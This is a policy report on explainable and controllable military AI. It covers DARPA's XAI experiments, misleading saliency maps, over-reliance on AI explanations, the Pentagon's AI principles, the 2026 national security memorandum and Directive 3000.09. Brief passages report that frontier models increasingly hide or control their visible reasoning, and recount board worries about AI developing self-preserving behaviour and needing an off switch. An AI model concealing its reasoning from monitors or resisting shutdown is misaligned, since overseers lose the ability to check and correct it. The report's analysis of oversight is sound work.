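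*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the clearest performance gain that any of the teams reported. People defended a base in the game StarCraft II and chose when to hand control to an AI helper in which the researchers had planted faults. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying explanations of recorded games, players used the helper more when it would do well and less when it would fail. Some even moved their own troops to draw enemies out of the area that triggered the fault. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

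The players had a lot of help, though, from an experimenter who taught them to use the display and repeatedly had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. The faults also had definite triggers that an explanation could reveal, whereas a real network's errors may have no such clear trigger. The AI was too complex to explain in real time, so Druce and colleagues gave no explanations during play. The players performed better in a fast game because of what they had learned beforehand.

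Advisable systems take guidance from their users. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on self-driving cars that could take written rules as advice, so that people could supply knowledge of the world missing from the training data. Turek reported that this made driving safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. People may trust a machine more if they can correct it. But their advice can be wrong, and it can make the system behave differently from the version that engineers tested.

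### What did not work

Druce and colleagues began with an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. It seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but when they tried to show why, their software kept producing explanations that made no sense. When they removed the enemies, or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations instead of learning a general rule, so there was nothing meaningful to explain. More varied training helped. In another game, after training on 10,000 variants, one learning method coped with 90% of new variants and another with 80%.

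The failure was useful because the attempt to explain the agent revealed that it could not cope with small changes to the game. The agent would have passed an ordinary test on the unaltered game. Trying to explain a weapon's software would be worthwhile for the same reason, even if no operator ever saw an explanation.

People's expectations were another obstacle. Some players decided after a few failures that the helper was terrible and avoided it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many thought the machine was afraid or using tactics when it was just attacking the nearest enemy. An early version of the task was so complicated that the researchers thought they could not cover the AI's behaviour in the hour or so each player had with the explanations.

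Gunning, Turek and two colleagues reviewed the program in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021) and judged that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to another doctor. Software that could adapt to each user automatically was still well beyond the state of the art. They also thought developers needed simpler and better established ways to measure whether an explanation works. DARPA had originally wanted a computational model, based on psychology, to predict whether an explanation would work, but Turek's list of results does not include one.

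### Is there a trade-off?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of the rule lists, criticised DARPA's chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She pointed out that the chart did not come from real data, and that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or medical history, careful work usually produces an interpretable model about as accurate as an opaque one. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

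Rudin argues that many different models usually fit noisy data about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. People can then check the simple model, notice mistakes in the data and build a better version. The stroke rules support her argument because they ranked patients by risk nearly as well as a random forest, an opaque method that combines hundreds of decision trees.

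Her argument is weaker for pictures, sound and language. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and no short list of rules about pixels will separate launchers from fuel lorries, so a network has to construct its own features first. Rudin accepted this difference and worked on a network that labels a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a similar wing. Chen, Li and colleagues reported in *This Looks Like That* (2019) that it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with similar opaque networks. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) then found that the network was less interpretable than it seemed, because what it treats as similar may not look similar to a person, and image compression can change the match.

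Other evidence suggests that even where accuracy and explainability do trade off, the relationship is not the smooth slope on DARPA's chart. Lukas-Valentin Herm, in a dissertation at the University of Würzburg, compared several methods on real tasks and asked users how explainable they found them. The methods fell into three groups rather than along a gradual line. Explanation tools can also raise accuracy, even when the network itself remains opaque. A Berkeley technique called guided zoom checks whether a network's evidence for a label resembles the evidence it used in training, and corrects the label if not. Turek reported that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

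The chart also measures only the machine's performance, but an armed force needs the machine and its crew to perform well together. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one whose failures nobody can predict. That advantage only matters when a person has time to intervene. If the machine must act alone, its accuracy matters more.

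The strength of the speed argument's claim that opaque systems perform better depends on the type of data. The claim is weak for radar tracks, which fit Rudin's argument well. It is stronger for camera images, where a force that insisted on a fully interpretable model would probably lose some accuracy.

### Explanations that mislead

For images, the most common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to the network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that shows what the network learned should change completely as a result. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed and mostly traced the outlines of objects, which looked convincing because people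 also look at outlines. Other methods passed, including Grad-CAM, which one of DARPA's teams used. An officer could not tell a good method from a bad one by looking at the screen, so engineers have to run such checks before use.

Even a faithful explanation of a system may lead people to accept the system's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no improvement over showing the AI's confidence, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

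Researchers from the US Army and two universities found a similar result with a language model in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026). They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw the model's written explanations, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but none of the styles significantly changed their accuracy.

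An explanation can make people rely on an AI more without making them more accurate. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. If an explanation makes people 3 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer, they gain about 2 correct decisions. If it also makes them 7 points more likely to accept a wrong one, they lose about 2. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, although they had not planned that analysis in advance.

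This pattern is common but not universal. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that explanations by rules or by examples have often made people rely on wrong predictions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and lay people judged medical images, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. But in their work on emergency medicine, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues review some earlier experiments in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice. The StarCraft players also became more selective, but they learned where the system failed, while most of the other experiments gave people reasons for one answer at a time.

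### Explanations when time is short

Reading an AI's explanation takes time. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. Compared with a suggestion alone, they took 1.9 times as long over the second choice when an explanation highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

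Suppose the same ratios held for targets, and an officer considered a bare label for 5 seconds. A text explanation would then add 15 seconds. That may be too long for a crew with a missile thirty seconds away, because it would use half of the time they have. Volume, rather than reaction time, is the limit for a staff checking the 5,000 possible targets a day that Maven can reportedly produce. The explanations would add about 21 hours of work a day, which three more people could do in one shift.

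Time pressure can also make people rely more on an AI's advice. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an average measure of that reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase was modest, and the study had only 28 participants, none of them in combat. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a hurried operator will catch the machine's mistakes.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied decisions under conditions closer to combat. They gave 35 surgeons, doctors and other medical staff a limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions when a simulated AI summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The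 summary alone brought no significant improvement. Neither version slowed participants down, perhaps because they read the summary as the case unfolded and used the final recommendation to check their own view. This suggests that information that builds up during a search takes less time to use than an explanation that appears just before the shot, although a summary of the evidence does not explain why an AI reached its answer.

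Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment seems to matter a good deal. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In another, people decided for themselves first, and those with less time were less likely to change their minds and accept the AI's advice. In both, people with less time were more likely to stick with whichever judgment came first. A designer who wants an independent check should therefore ask for the officer's judgment before showing the label. But in a third experiment, people under time pressure were faster and about as accurate when they saw the recommendation first, so the independent check takes extra time.

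Spending more time on an explanation does not guarantee better understanding. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to work out which goal a game-playing agent was pursuing. Those who thought longer were not significantly more accurate. Marusich and colleagues found that people took much longer to answer after extremely persuasive explanations but were not right more often. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so the total time was even longer.

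### Successor programs and language models

DARPA's later programs focus more on understanding before use when a system can be relied on than on explaining each output as it appears. Turek devoted the second half of the 2021 briefing to decisions with no right answer, and proposed comparing a machine's choices with the range of choices that trusted people make. In 2022 DARPA started In the Moment, which applies this idea to battlefield triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first and experts disagree. Its researchers study whether people are more willing to delegate to software whose priorities match those of a trusted medic. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, also from 2022, combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and aims to let engineers verify more of what the system does. AI Quantified, from 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system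 can and cannot do.

Language models make the woodpecker problem more serious. DARPA's teams had to build special software to produce a written reason, but a language model will write a fluent one on request for any answer, even a wrong one. Marusich and colleagues point out that it can also make the reason more persuasive without any increase in its confidence in the prediction. Users' liking for explanations, one of the program's most consistent findings, is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanations are true.

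The experiments' results may not apply to current systems, because GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect the same results, but did not repeat the experiment with people. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes for an explanation to hide, but its users would get less practice at spotting mistakes, and those that remained might be harder to see.

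Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. An analyst can better defend a language model's recommendation by citing the images and reports behind it, which another person can check, than by repeating the model's account of its reasoning.

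## The Pentagon's principles that AI be traceable and governable

The Pentagon began deciding what to require of military AI in general while DARPA's teams were still building software that explains its outputs. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the request to a revolt at Google, where some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which later led to the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more such resistance.

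The Defense Innovation Board worked for 15 months on its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019. It consulted more than 100 experts and tested its ideas in a tabletop exercise and a classified session. The board knew the argument for speed and quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, on decisions that might take "seconds and microseconds". It still proposed five principles, and the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020 after rewording each one.

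### The two wordings

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists the final principles as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.

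The changes to "traceable" and "governable" were these:

| | October 2019 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable: who understands | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| Traceable: what has to meet the standard | the Pentagon's "AI engineering discipline" | AI capabilities, as people develop and deploy them |
| Traceable: methods to understand | those "of its AI systems" | those "applicable to AI capabilities" |
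| Governable: what to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: how a system is stopped | "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| Governable: when | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |
| Verb | "should" | "will" |

Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language that suited the department. He cited "relevant personnel" as a place where the Pentagon had gone further than its advisers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). That wording does go further, because a few engineers at headquarters could satisfy the board's version, while the relevant personnel surely also include the officer who approves a strike and the lawyer who advises on it. The new version also applies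 to each capability, so a critic can object that a particular system is untraceable, as well as that the Pentagon's engineers generally know too little. Another change may weaken the requirement, because someone who has learned how neural networks work arguably understands methods "applicable to AI capabilities" without having studied the network they are using.

"Unintended consequences" is wider than "harm or disruption" but harder to test for, because testers can list harms in advance more easily than consequences.

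The Defense Innovation Board argued most about the off switch. Klare reports that an early draft required only an ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems. Some members thought this left too much to chance, and the board added "human or automated". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* describes how Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, worried about software that evolves self-preserving behaviour its designers never wanted. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'" before everyone voted in favour. Four months later the Pentagon removed the added words, which returned the principle almost to its draft wording.

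Even the Defense Innovation Board's wording, "human or automated," did not guarantee that a person could switch off an AI system, because an automatic switch alone would satisfy it. In a footnote to the supporting document for its *AI Principles*, the board explained that it had not required every AI system to be fully capable of being disabled because the Pentagon already used weapons without AI that nobody could turn off or call back after a certain point. A stricter rule for AI might constrain the department.

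For fast systems, the more important loss may be the explicit mention of automatic shutdown, because a manual switch is useless to an operator who has no time to step in. The board had suggested borrowing from stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices pass a set threshold. A weapon might need a new authorisation after using a set amount of force. Such a limit works at machine speed, without anyone having to understand the system's latest decision. The 2020 wording permits both automatic and manual limits but does not specifically require either.

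The Pentagon also dropped the word "escalatory". The principle still covers unintended escalation, which is a form of unintended behaviour, but the board was specifically concerned that AI systems on two sides could react to each other so quickly that leaders would have no time to find a diplomatic way out.

### Understanding without a reason for each output

Traceability requires that the relevant people have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. It does not require a reason for each output, although several readers in 2019 thought it required that or something close to it. Breaking Defense took the principles to mean that AI could not be a "black box", and CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, read "traceable" as including insight into how a system arrives at its outcome.

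The board treated the black box as a research problem, mentioning it in a recommendation to fund work on whether AI results can be reproduced. It discussed explainable AI, including DARPA's program, under the principle "reliable", as one possible way to verify a system. The board wrote that how much "explainability or assurance" a system needs should depend on its mission, with perhaps none needed if no life, well-being or property is at risk, and a higher standard if lives are at stake.

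This is nearly the reverse of the speed argument, in which a force gives up explanation first in the engagements where lives depend on it. But the words "or assurance" leave a way to reconcile the two, because the builders of a ship's missile defence could meet the higher standard with very thorough testing and no explanations.

### The records behind a wrong identification

Take the target-recognition network again. It gives a fuel lorry a score of 0.93 for "launcher", an officer approves the strike, and the driver dies. The board's supporting document describes several kinds of record that would make such a system traceable. Applied to this case, they might look like this:

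| Record | Main readers | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet: where the training pictures came from, who labelled them, what uses they suit | Engineers, testers, buyers | Whether the network had seen lorries in places like this |
| Model card and design documents: how the network works, test results, known weaknesses | Testers, commanders, lawyers | Whether anyone knew of the weakness and warned the users |
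| Probe results: invented cases run regularly on the network in service | Engineers, program managers | Whether it had become less accurate since testing |
| Use log: who used it, with what authority and for what purpose | Commanders, investigators | Whether staff used it for something it was not built for |
| Saved picture, score and software version, for an after-action review | Investigators, engineers | What the network received and produced on the day |

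Suppose the datasheet shows that 9,500 of the 10,000 launchers in the training pictures stood on sand, but only 200 of the 10,000 lorries did. The dead driver's lorry was parked on sand, so investigators suspect that the sand led the network to classify it as a launcher. Because they have the picture and the exact version of the network, they can test this by covering the sand in the picture and running the network again. A large drop in the launcher score would be good evidence that they are right. Nobody had this explanation when the officer approved the strike, but the records let engineers work it out a week later, when they have more time.

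One mistake does not prove that the network is faulty. If its model card gives an error rate of 3 in 100 for lorries, the Pentagon should have expected it to label an occasional lorry as a launcher. Many log entries taken together are more informative. If the network processed 500 lorries that month and labelled 60 of them as launchers, when the error rate on the card implies about 15, it is doing much worse than in testing. But to find this out, somebody has to establish what the 500 vehicles really were. Staff look again at a site they have bombed, but have much less reason to go back to a vehicle they left alone. The board warned that some systems that keep receiving new data may have no confirmed answer to compare their output with.

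Even perfect records would leave some questions open. The log might show that the officer approved the strike after eight seconds, but not whether the officer thought carefully or acted out of habit. Nor can anyone determine who is to blame from the log alone. The board argued that commanders and operators can be held responsible only if they had suitable training and adequate information about how the system behaves. If testers knew about the sand and the officer never received the model card, much of the responsibility shifts to the people who fielded the network. The wording the Pentagon adopted on responsibility is a little weaker than the board's proposal. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon left out "outcomes".

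Keeping these records takes almost no time in combat, but a small drone may lack the space and power to save every picture. The board wanted research on that trade-off. Fast adoption is a bigger problem, because somebody has to write, read and check the documents for every new version, and Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves little time for this work.

The Pentagon can describe pictures its own contractors collected, but companies that make commercial large language models generally keep much of their training data secret. An auditor who asks for such a model's data sources may get only a summary, even if the Pentagon is willing to wait.

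### From principles to programs

The Pentagon took years to put the principles into practice. In May 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks sent senior leaders a memorandum on implementing responsible AI (Department of Defense, 2021), and in June 2022 she signed a *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. The pathway divides the work into more than 60 "lines of effort" for offices across the department. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes the pathway's "cornerstone" as a toolkit for the people who build and buy AI. The toolkit guides project teams through an assessment, from defining the system's purpose to monitoring it in service, and one stage is called "Log for Traceability".

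The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that any AI in them be designed, developed, deployed and used consistently with both the principles and the pathway. The principles also apply to other AI, including decision-support software, but the directive's stronger requirement does not.

In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that many parts of the Pentagon were acquiring, developing or using AI without department-wide guidance on how to acquire it. The Pentagon intended to issue such guidance but had no concrete plans or timeline. This gap is particularly serious for traceability, because the contract is where a buyer can oblige a supplier to hand over a datasheet. A program office that does not require one in the contract may have no right to it after an accident.

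In November 2023 the AI office issued a new strategy, which GAO accepted as meeting an earlier recommendation. But in a fiscal year 2025 report, the DoD Inspector General found that the office was still developing a plan to implement the strategy, more than four years after the Pentagon adopted the principles.

Findings like these are evidence about guidance and plans, but only weak evidence about what programs do. A team may have kept excellent records without instructions from above, or filled in the toolkit's forms without looking at its data. To learn how far programs comply, an auditor would have to sample fielded systems and ask for each one's datasheet, test results and log.

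### Records that outsiders cannot read

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI can add a second black box to the one created by government secrecy. Secrecy already hides much of what national security agencies do. When they use AI that they cannot fully explain themselves, it becomes even harder for the public, the courts and most of Congress to check that officials are acting lawfully and competently.

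Traceability makes military AI slightly more transparent to the "relevant personnel", who are insiders, but not to anyone outside. The lorry driver's family will never see the datasheet, and neither will a university researcher who might have noticed the sand at once. Civilian AI has benefited a good deal from outside researchers, such as those who tested saliency maps and found that some were misleading.

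Supporters of secrecy can reply that publication would help the enemy. An enemy who learned from a datasheet that nearly all the launchers stood on sand would know to park its own on grass. Even if a datasheet is secret, inspectors general, congressional committees and GAO have staff with security clearances who can read it and publish what is safe, as the Inspector General did with a redacted version of the report on the AI office. But they can't audit a log that nobody kept, so keeping internal records has to come first.

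The reply seems right about datasheets, but it doesn't cover everything the Pentagon withholds. An enemy would learn very little from the number of fielded systems with complete records, or the number of wrong identifications that investigators traced to software. The reply also depends on overseers asking for the records, getting them promptly and employing people who can interpret them, and Deeks's objection stands where they don't.

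### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a different list. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, has four pillars. Agencies are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source technology, assure that AI works and stays under control, and keep commanders and agency heads accountable for its lawful use. Under the assurance pillar, all AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The public text does not include the words "traceable" or "explainable".

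Controllability is the nearest equivalent of "governable". The White House defines it as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". This is stricter than the 2020 principle in one respect, because an agency that monitors outcomes has to find out what the 500 vehicles were. It is looser in that people may do all the monitoring, while the 2020 principle requires the system itself to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. It is also looser because "corrective action" could mean switching a weapon off in mid-flight or retraining its software the following month. The definition does not mention disengaging or deactivating anything, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reasonably takes the standard to mean, among other things, that an AI system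 is "severable", so that people can cut it off.

Steerability, "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", has no counterpart among the five principles. People can steer a network without understanding how it works inside, though the phrase "internal behavior" may suggest otherwise. If engineers retrain the launcher network on thousands of images of lorries parked on sand and it makes fewer mistakes, they have shaped its behaviour but still can't say what any of its weights does.

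The new definition of robustness is stricter than the 2020 principle, which requires testing only within defined uses. A robust system must keep up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A network that recognised launchers only on sand would fail this standard even if the Pentagon meant to use it only in deserts.

An opaque system could therefore satisfy all four requirements, provided that it performed well in tests and people could monitor and correct it. Much the same was true of the 2020 principles, which never required a reason for each output. The memorandum omits their demand for auditable data sources and design documents, but it keeps parts of traceability under other names. Agencies have 120 days to set up training in what current AI can and cannot do and to propose standard methods of testing. Suppliers must not be able to "materially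 modify" a system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval, which in practice should produce a record of versions. An investigator in the lorry case could therefore probably learn which version was running and how it had done in tests, but the datasheet that revealed the sand is the record most likely to be missing.

The same clause forbids any company from having the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces rely on. The 2020 principles addressed whether a misbehaving system could be stopped, but in 2026, after the quarrel with Anthropic, the White House was at least as concerned about who could stop it.

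The public texts leave the 2020 principles in force. The White House rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI, "and associated guidance". But the Pentagon had adopted the principles more than four years before that order, during Trump's first term, so it would be a stretch to call them associated guidance. The new memorandum never names them. The Pentagon's web page announcing the principles now has a banner placing it in a "historical collection" that may be outdated, but that banner is a label for old web pages and does not repeal the principles.

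Still, the principles are in a weaker position than they were. Trump ordered the Pentagon to align all its relevant policies with the memorandum and review them every year, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* takes Hegseth's January order to imply that earlier restraints are open to reassessment. The memorandum doesn't conflict with traceability, so Hegseth can keep that principle, but he isn't required to. The principles are tied to weapons through the 2023 directive, and Trump has ordered a new version of it. If the Pentagon omits the clause linking them, a weapon's builders could meet the directive without an auditable account of its training data.

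## American rules on human judgment over force

The Pentagon's ethical principles cover every military use of AI, but its rules for weapons that choose their own targets are older and more specific. The Department of Defense first issued these rules in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, and replaced them with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) under the same number.

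Both versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allow it to field weapons, including lethal ones, that select and attack targets by themselves. Neither version uses the phrase "in the loop" or requires a person to approve the target before a weapon fires, though many people believe the directive does. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an autonomous weapon belongs to one of a few exempt classes, three senior officials must also approve it before development and again before fielding.

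### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Neither version defines the phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the United Nations called it deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. An officer attacking vehicles near a town may need to look at each one, while a captain who switches on an automatic gun against missiles in the open ocean mainly has to judge whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

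People can exercise this judgment long before a weapon fires. The officials who review a weapon before development check that its design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes", a phrase the Pentagon added in 2023. Suppose a commander studies a valley, confirms that no civilians are there, sets a time limit and launches a drone to hunt for tanks. That could be enough human judgment, even if nobody sees the tank before the drone hits it.

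Limits on time and place help to keep such a decision valid. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. A clock and a navigation system can enforce both limits at machine speed, though an enemy may be able to jam the navigation.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt a standard of "meaningful human control". "Control" arguably implies that a person can still direct the weapon during the attack, whereas a commander's judgment may end at launch. But Just Security considers "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous, so adopting it would not settle how much a person has to know or do.

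### What people must understand about a weapon

Under the 2023 directive, the interface between people and an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must "be readily understandable to trained operators", provide "transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of this requires the operator to know why the weapon picked a particular target.

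Another clause goes further, requiring designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", depending on how much harm an unintended attack could do. The 2012 version had no such clause. The Pentagon added it during the decade in which neural networks came to dominate image recognition, although the argument for speed would lead one to expect the opposite.

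But the clause, like the principle of traceability, does not require a reason for each output. An engineer might satisfy it by describing the network's training pictures, design and known errors. The Pentagon did not specify who the relevant personnel are or how complete their explanation must be.

The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy, including how an enemy might exploit it. To help people understand an event afterward, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester can require programs to collect data from systems in service.

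### Which weapons need senior approval

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. It amounts to four questions:

1. Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or will people use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, not people, to defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against time-critical or saturation attacks?
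3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

A weapon needs senior review only if the answer to all four questions is no. Otherwise it goes through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. Having a human in the loop is therefore one way to avoid the review, but the directive doesn't require it for every weapon.

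Before development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the reviewers.

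An approval covers only the weapon and the uses that the officials considered. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the approval, it needs a new review at both stages. This could slow frequent updates. The people running a drone program would have to decide, each time they wanted to put a new AI model into an approved drone, whether the model made it a substantially different weapon.

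### What the reviewers check

The reviewers check mostly plans and designs before development, and results before fielding:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows people to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the commander's limits, or stops or gets an operator's input | No separate check |
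| Anything that is not a target | The design and plan of use account for the risk to it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and staff will watch for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess how well the weapon works in those conditions |
| Corrections | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon in time to correct unintended behaviour |
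| Understanding | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training, and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

None of these checks sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for an operator to step in. The reviewers decide what standard the tests must meet, and it must fit the potential consequences of a mistake. The Pentagon interprets "minimizing" failures to mean that programs must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Programs do not have to reach the lowest possible risk, which would mean never firing.

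Speed and care can work together when engineers correct a faulty system. If a drone starts attacking lorries, retraining it in a day will prevent more harm than retraining it in a year. But the Pentagon requires tests after each change to make sure the correction hasn't damaged a safety feature, so a quick repair also depends on quick testing.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define such a need or set an expiration date for the waiver. In 2012 the Pentagon specified that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to obtain legal reviews when they buy or modify these weapons. Waiving the senior review does not remove the requirements for testing and human judgment,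 because they are in other parts of the directive.

### The exemption for urgent defence

Since 2012, the directive has exempted from senior review some weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which an officer has no time to study each incoming missile. The other requirements still apply, including realistic testing, trained operators, a legal review, an understandable interface and technology that relevant personnel can explain. For these weapons, the Pentagon has resolved the conflict between speed and human decisions by letting the machine choose when to fire but requiring people to understand it beforehand. The Pentagon has given up human approval of each shot, but the speed argument predicts that it would give up more.

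There is more reason to accept this for defence than for most attacks, because the enemy chooses the moment and the weapon protects people already in danger. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS* that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, military aircraft and other clearly military targets, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings, where mistakes would be harder to avoid.

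The exemption depends heavily on the operator's ability to intervene. The Pentagon defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun fires for two seconds at a time, its operator may be able to stop it only after the first burst. That may be acceptable if the burst only wastes ammunition on a flock of birds, but if it can bring down a friendly aircraft, the gun arguably doesn't meet the definition. Limiting the exemption to equipment targets gives little protection here, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

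In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption from senior review to networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The new exemption does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, so a shortage of time does not justify its breadth. For example, a gun protecting a robot boat could avoid senior review even if its operator had an hour to decide about each target and nobody's life depended on the boat.

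### A ship's gun

A gun that protects a warship at close range uses radar to find an incoming missile and a computer to aim and fire. In automatic mode it selects and engages targets by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon, but an officer can switch it off. Because it defends a crew against time-critical attacks by shooting at missiles, it needs no senior review. The officials responsible for the gun should record why it is exempt before development and again before fielding.

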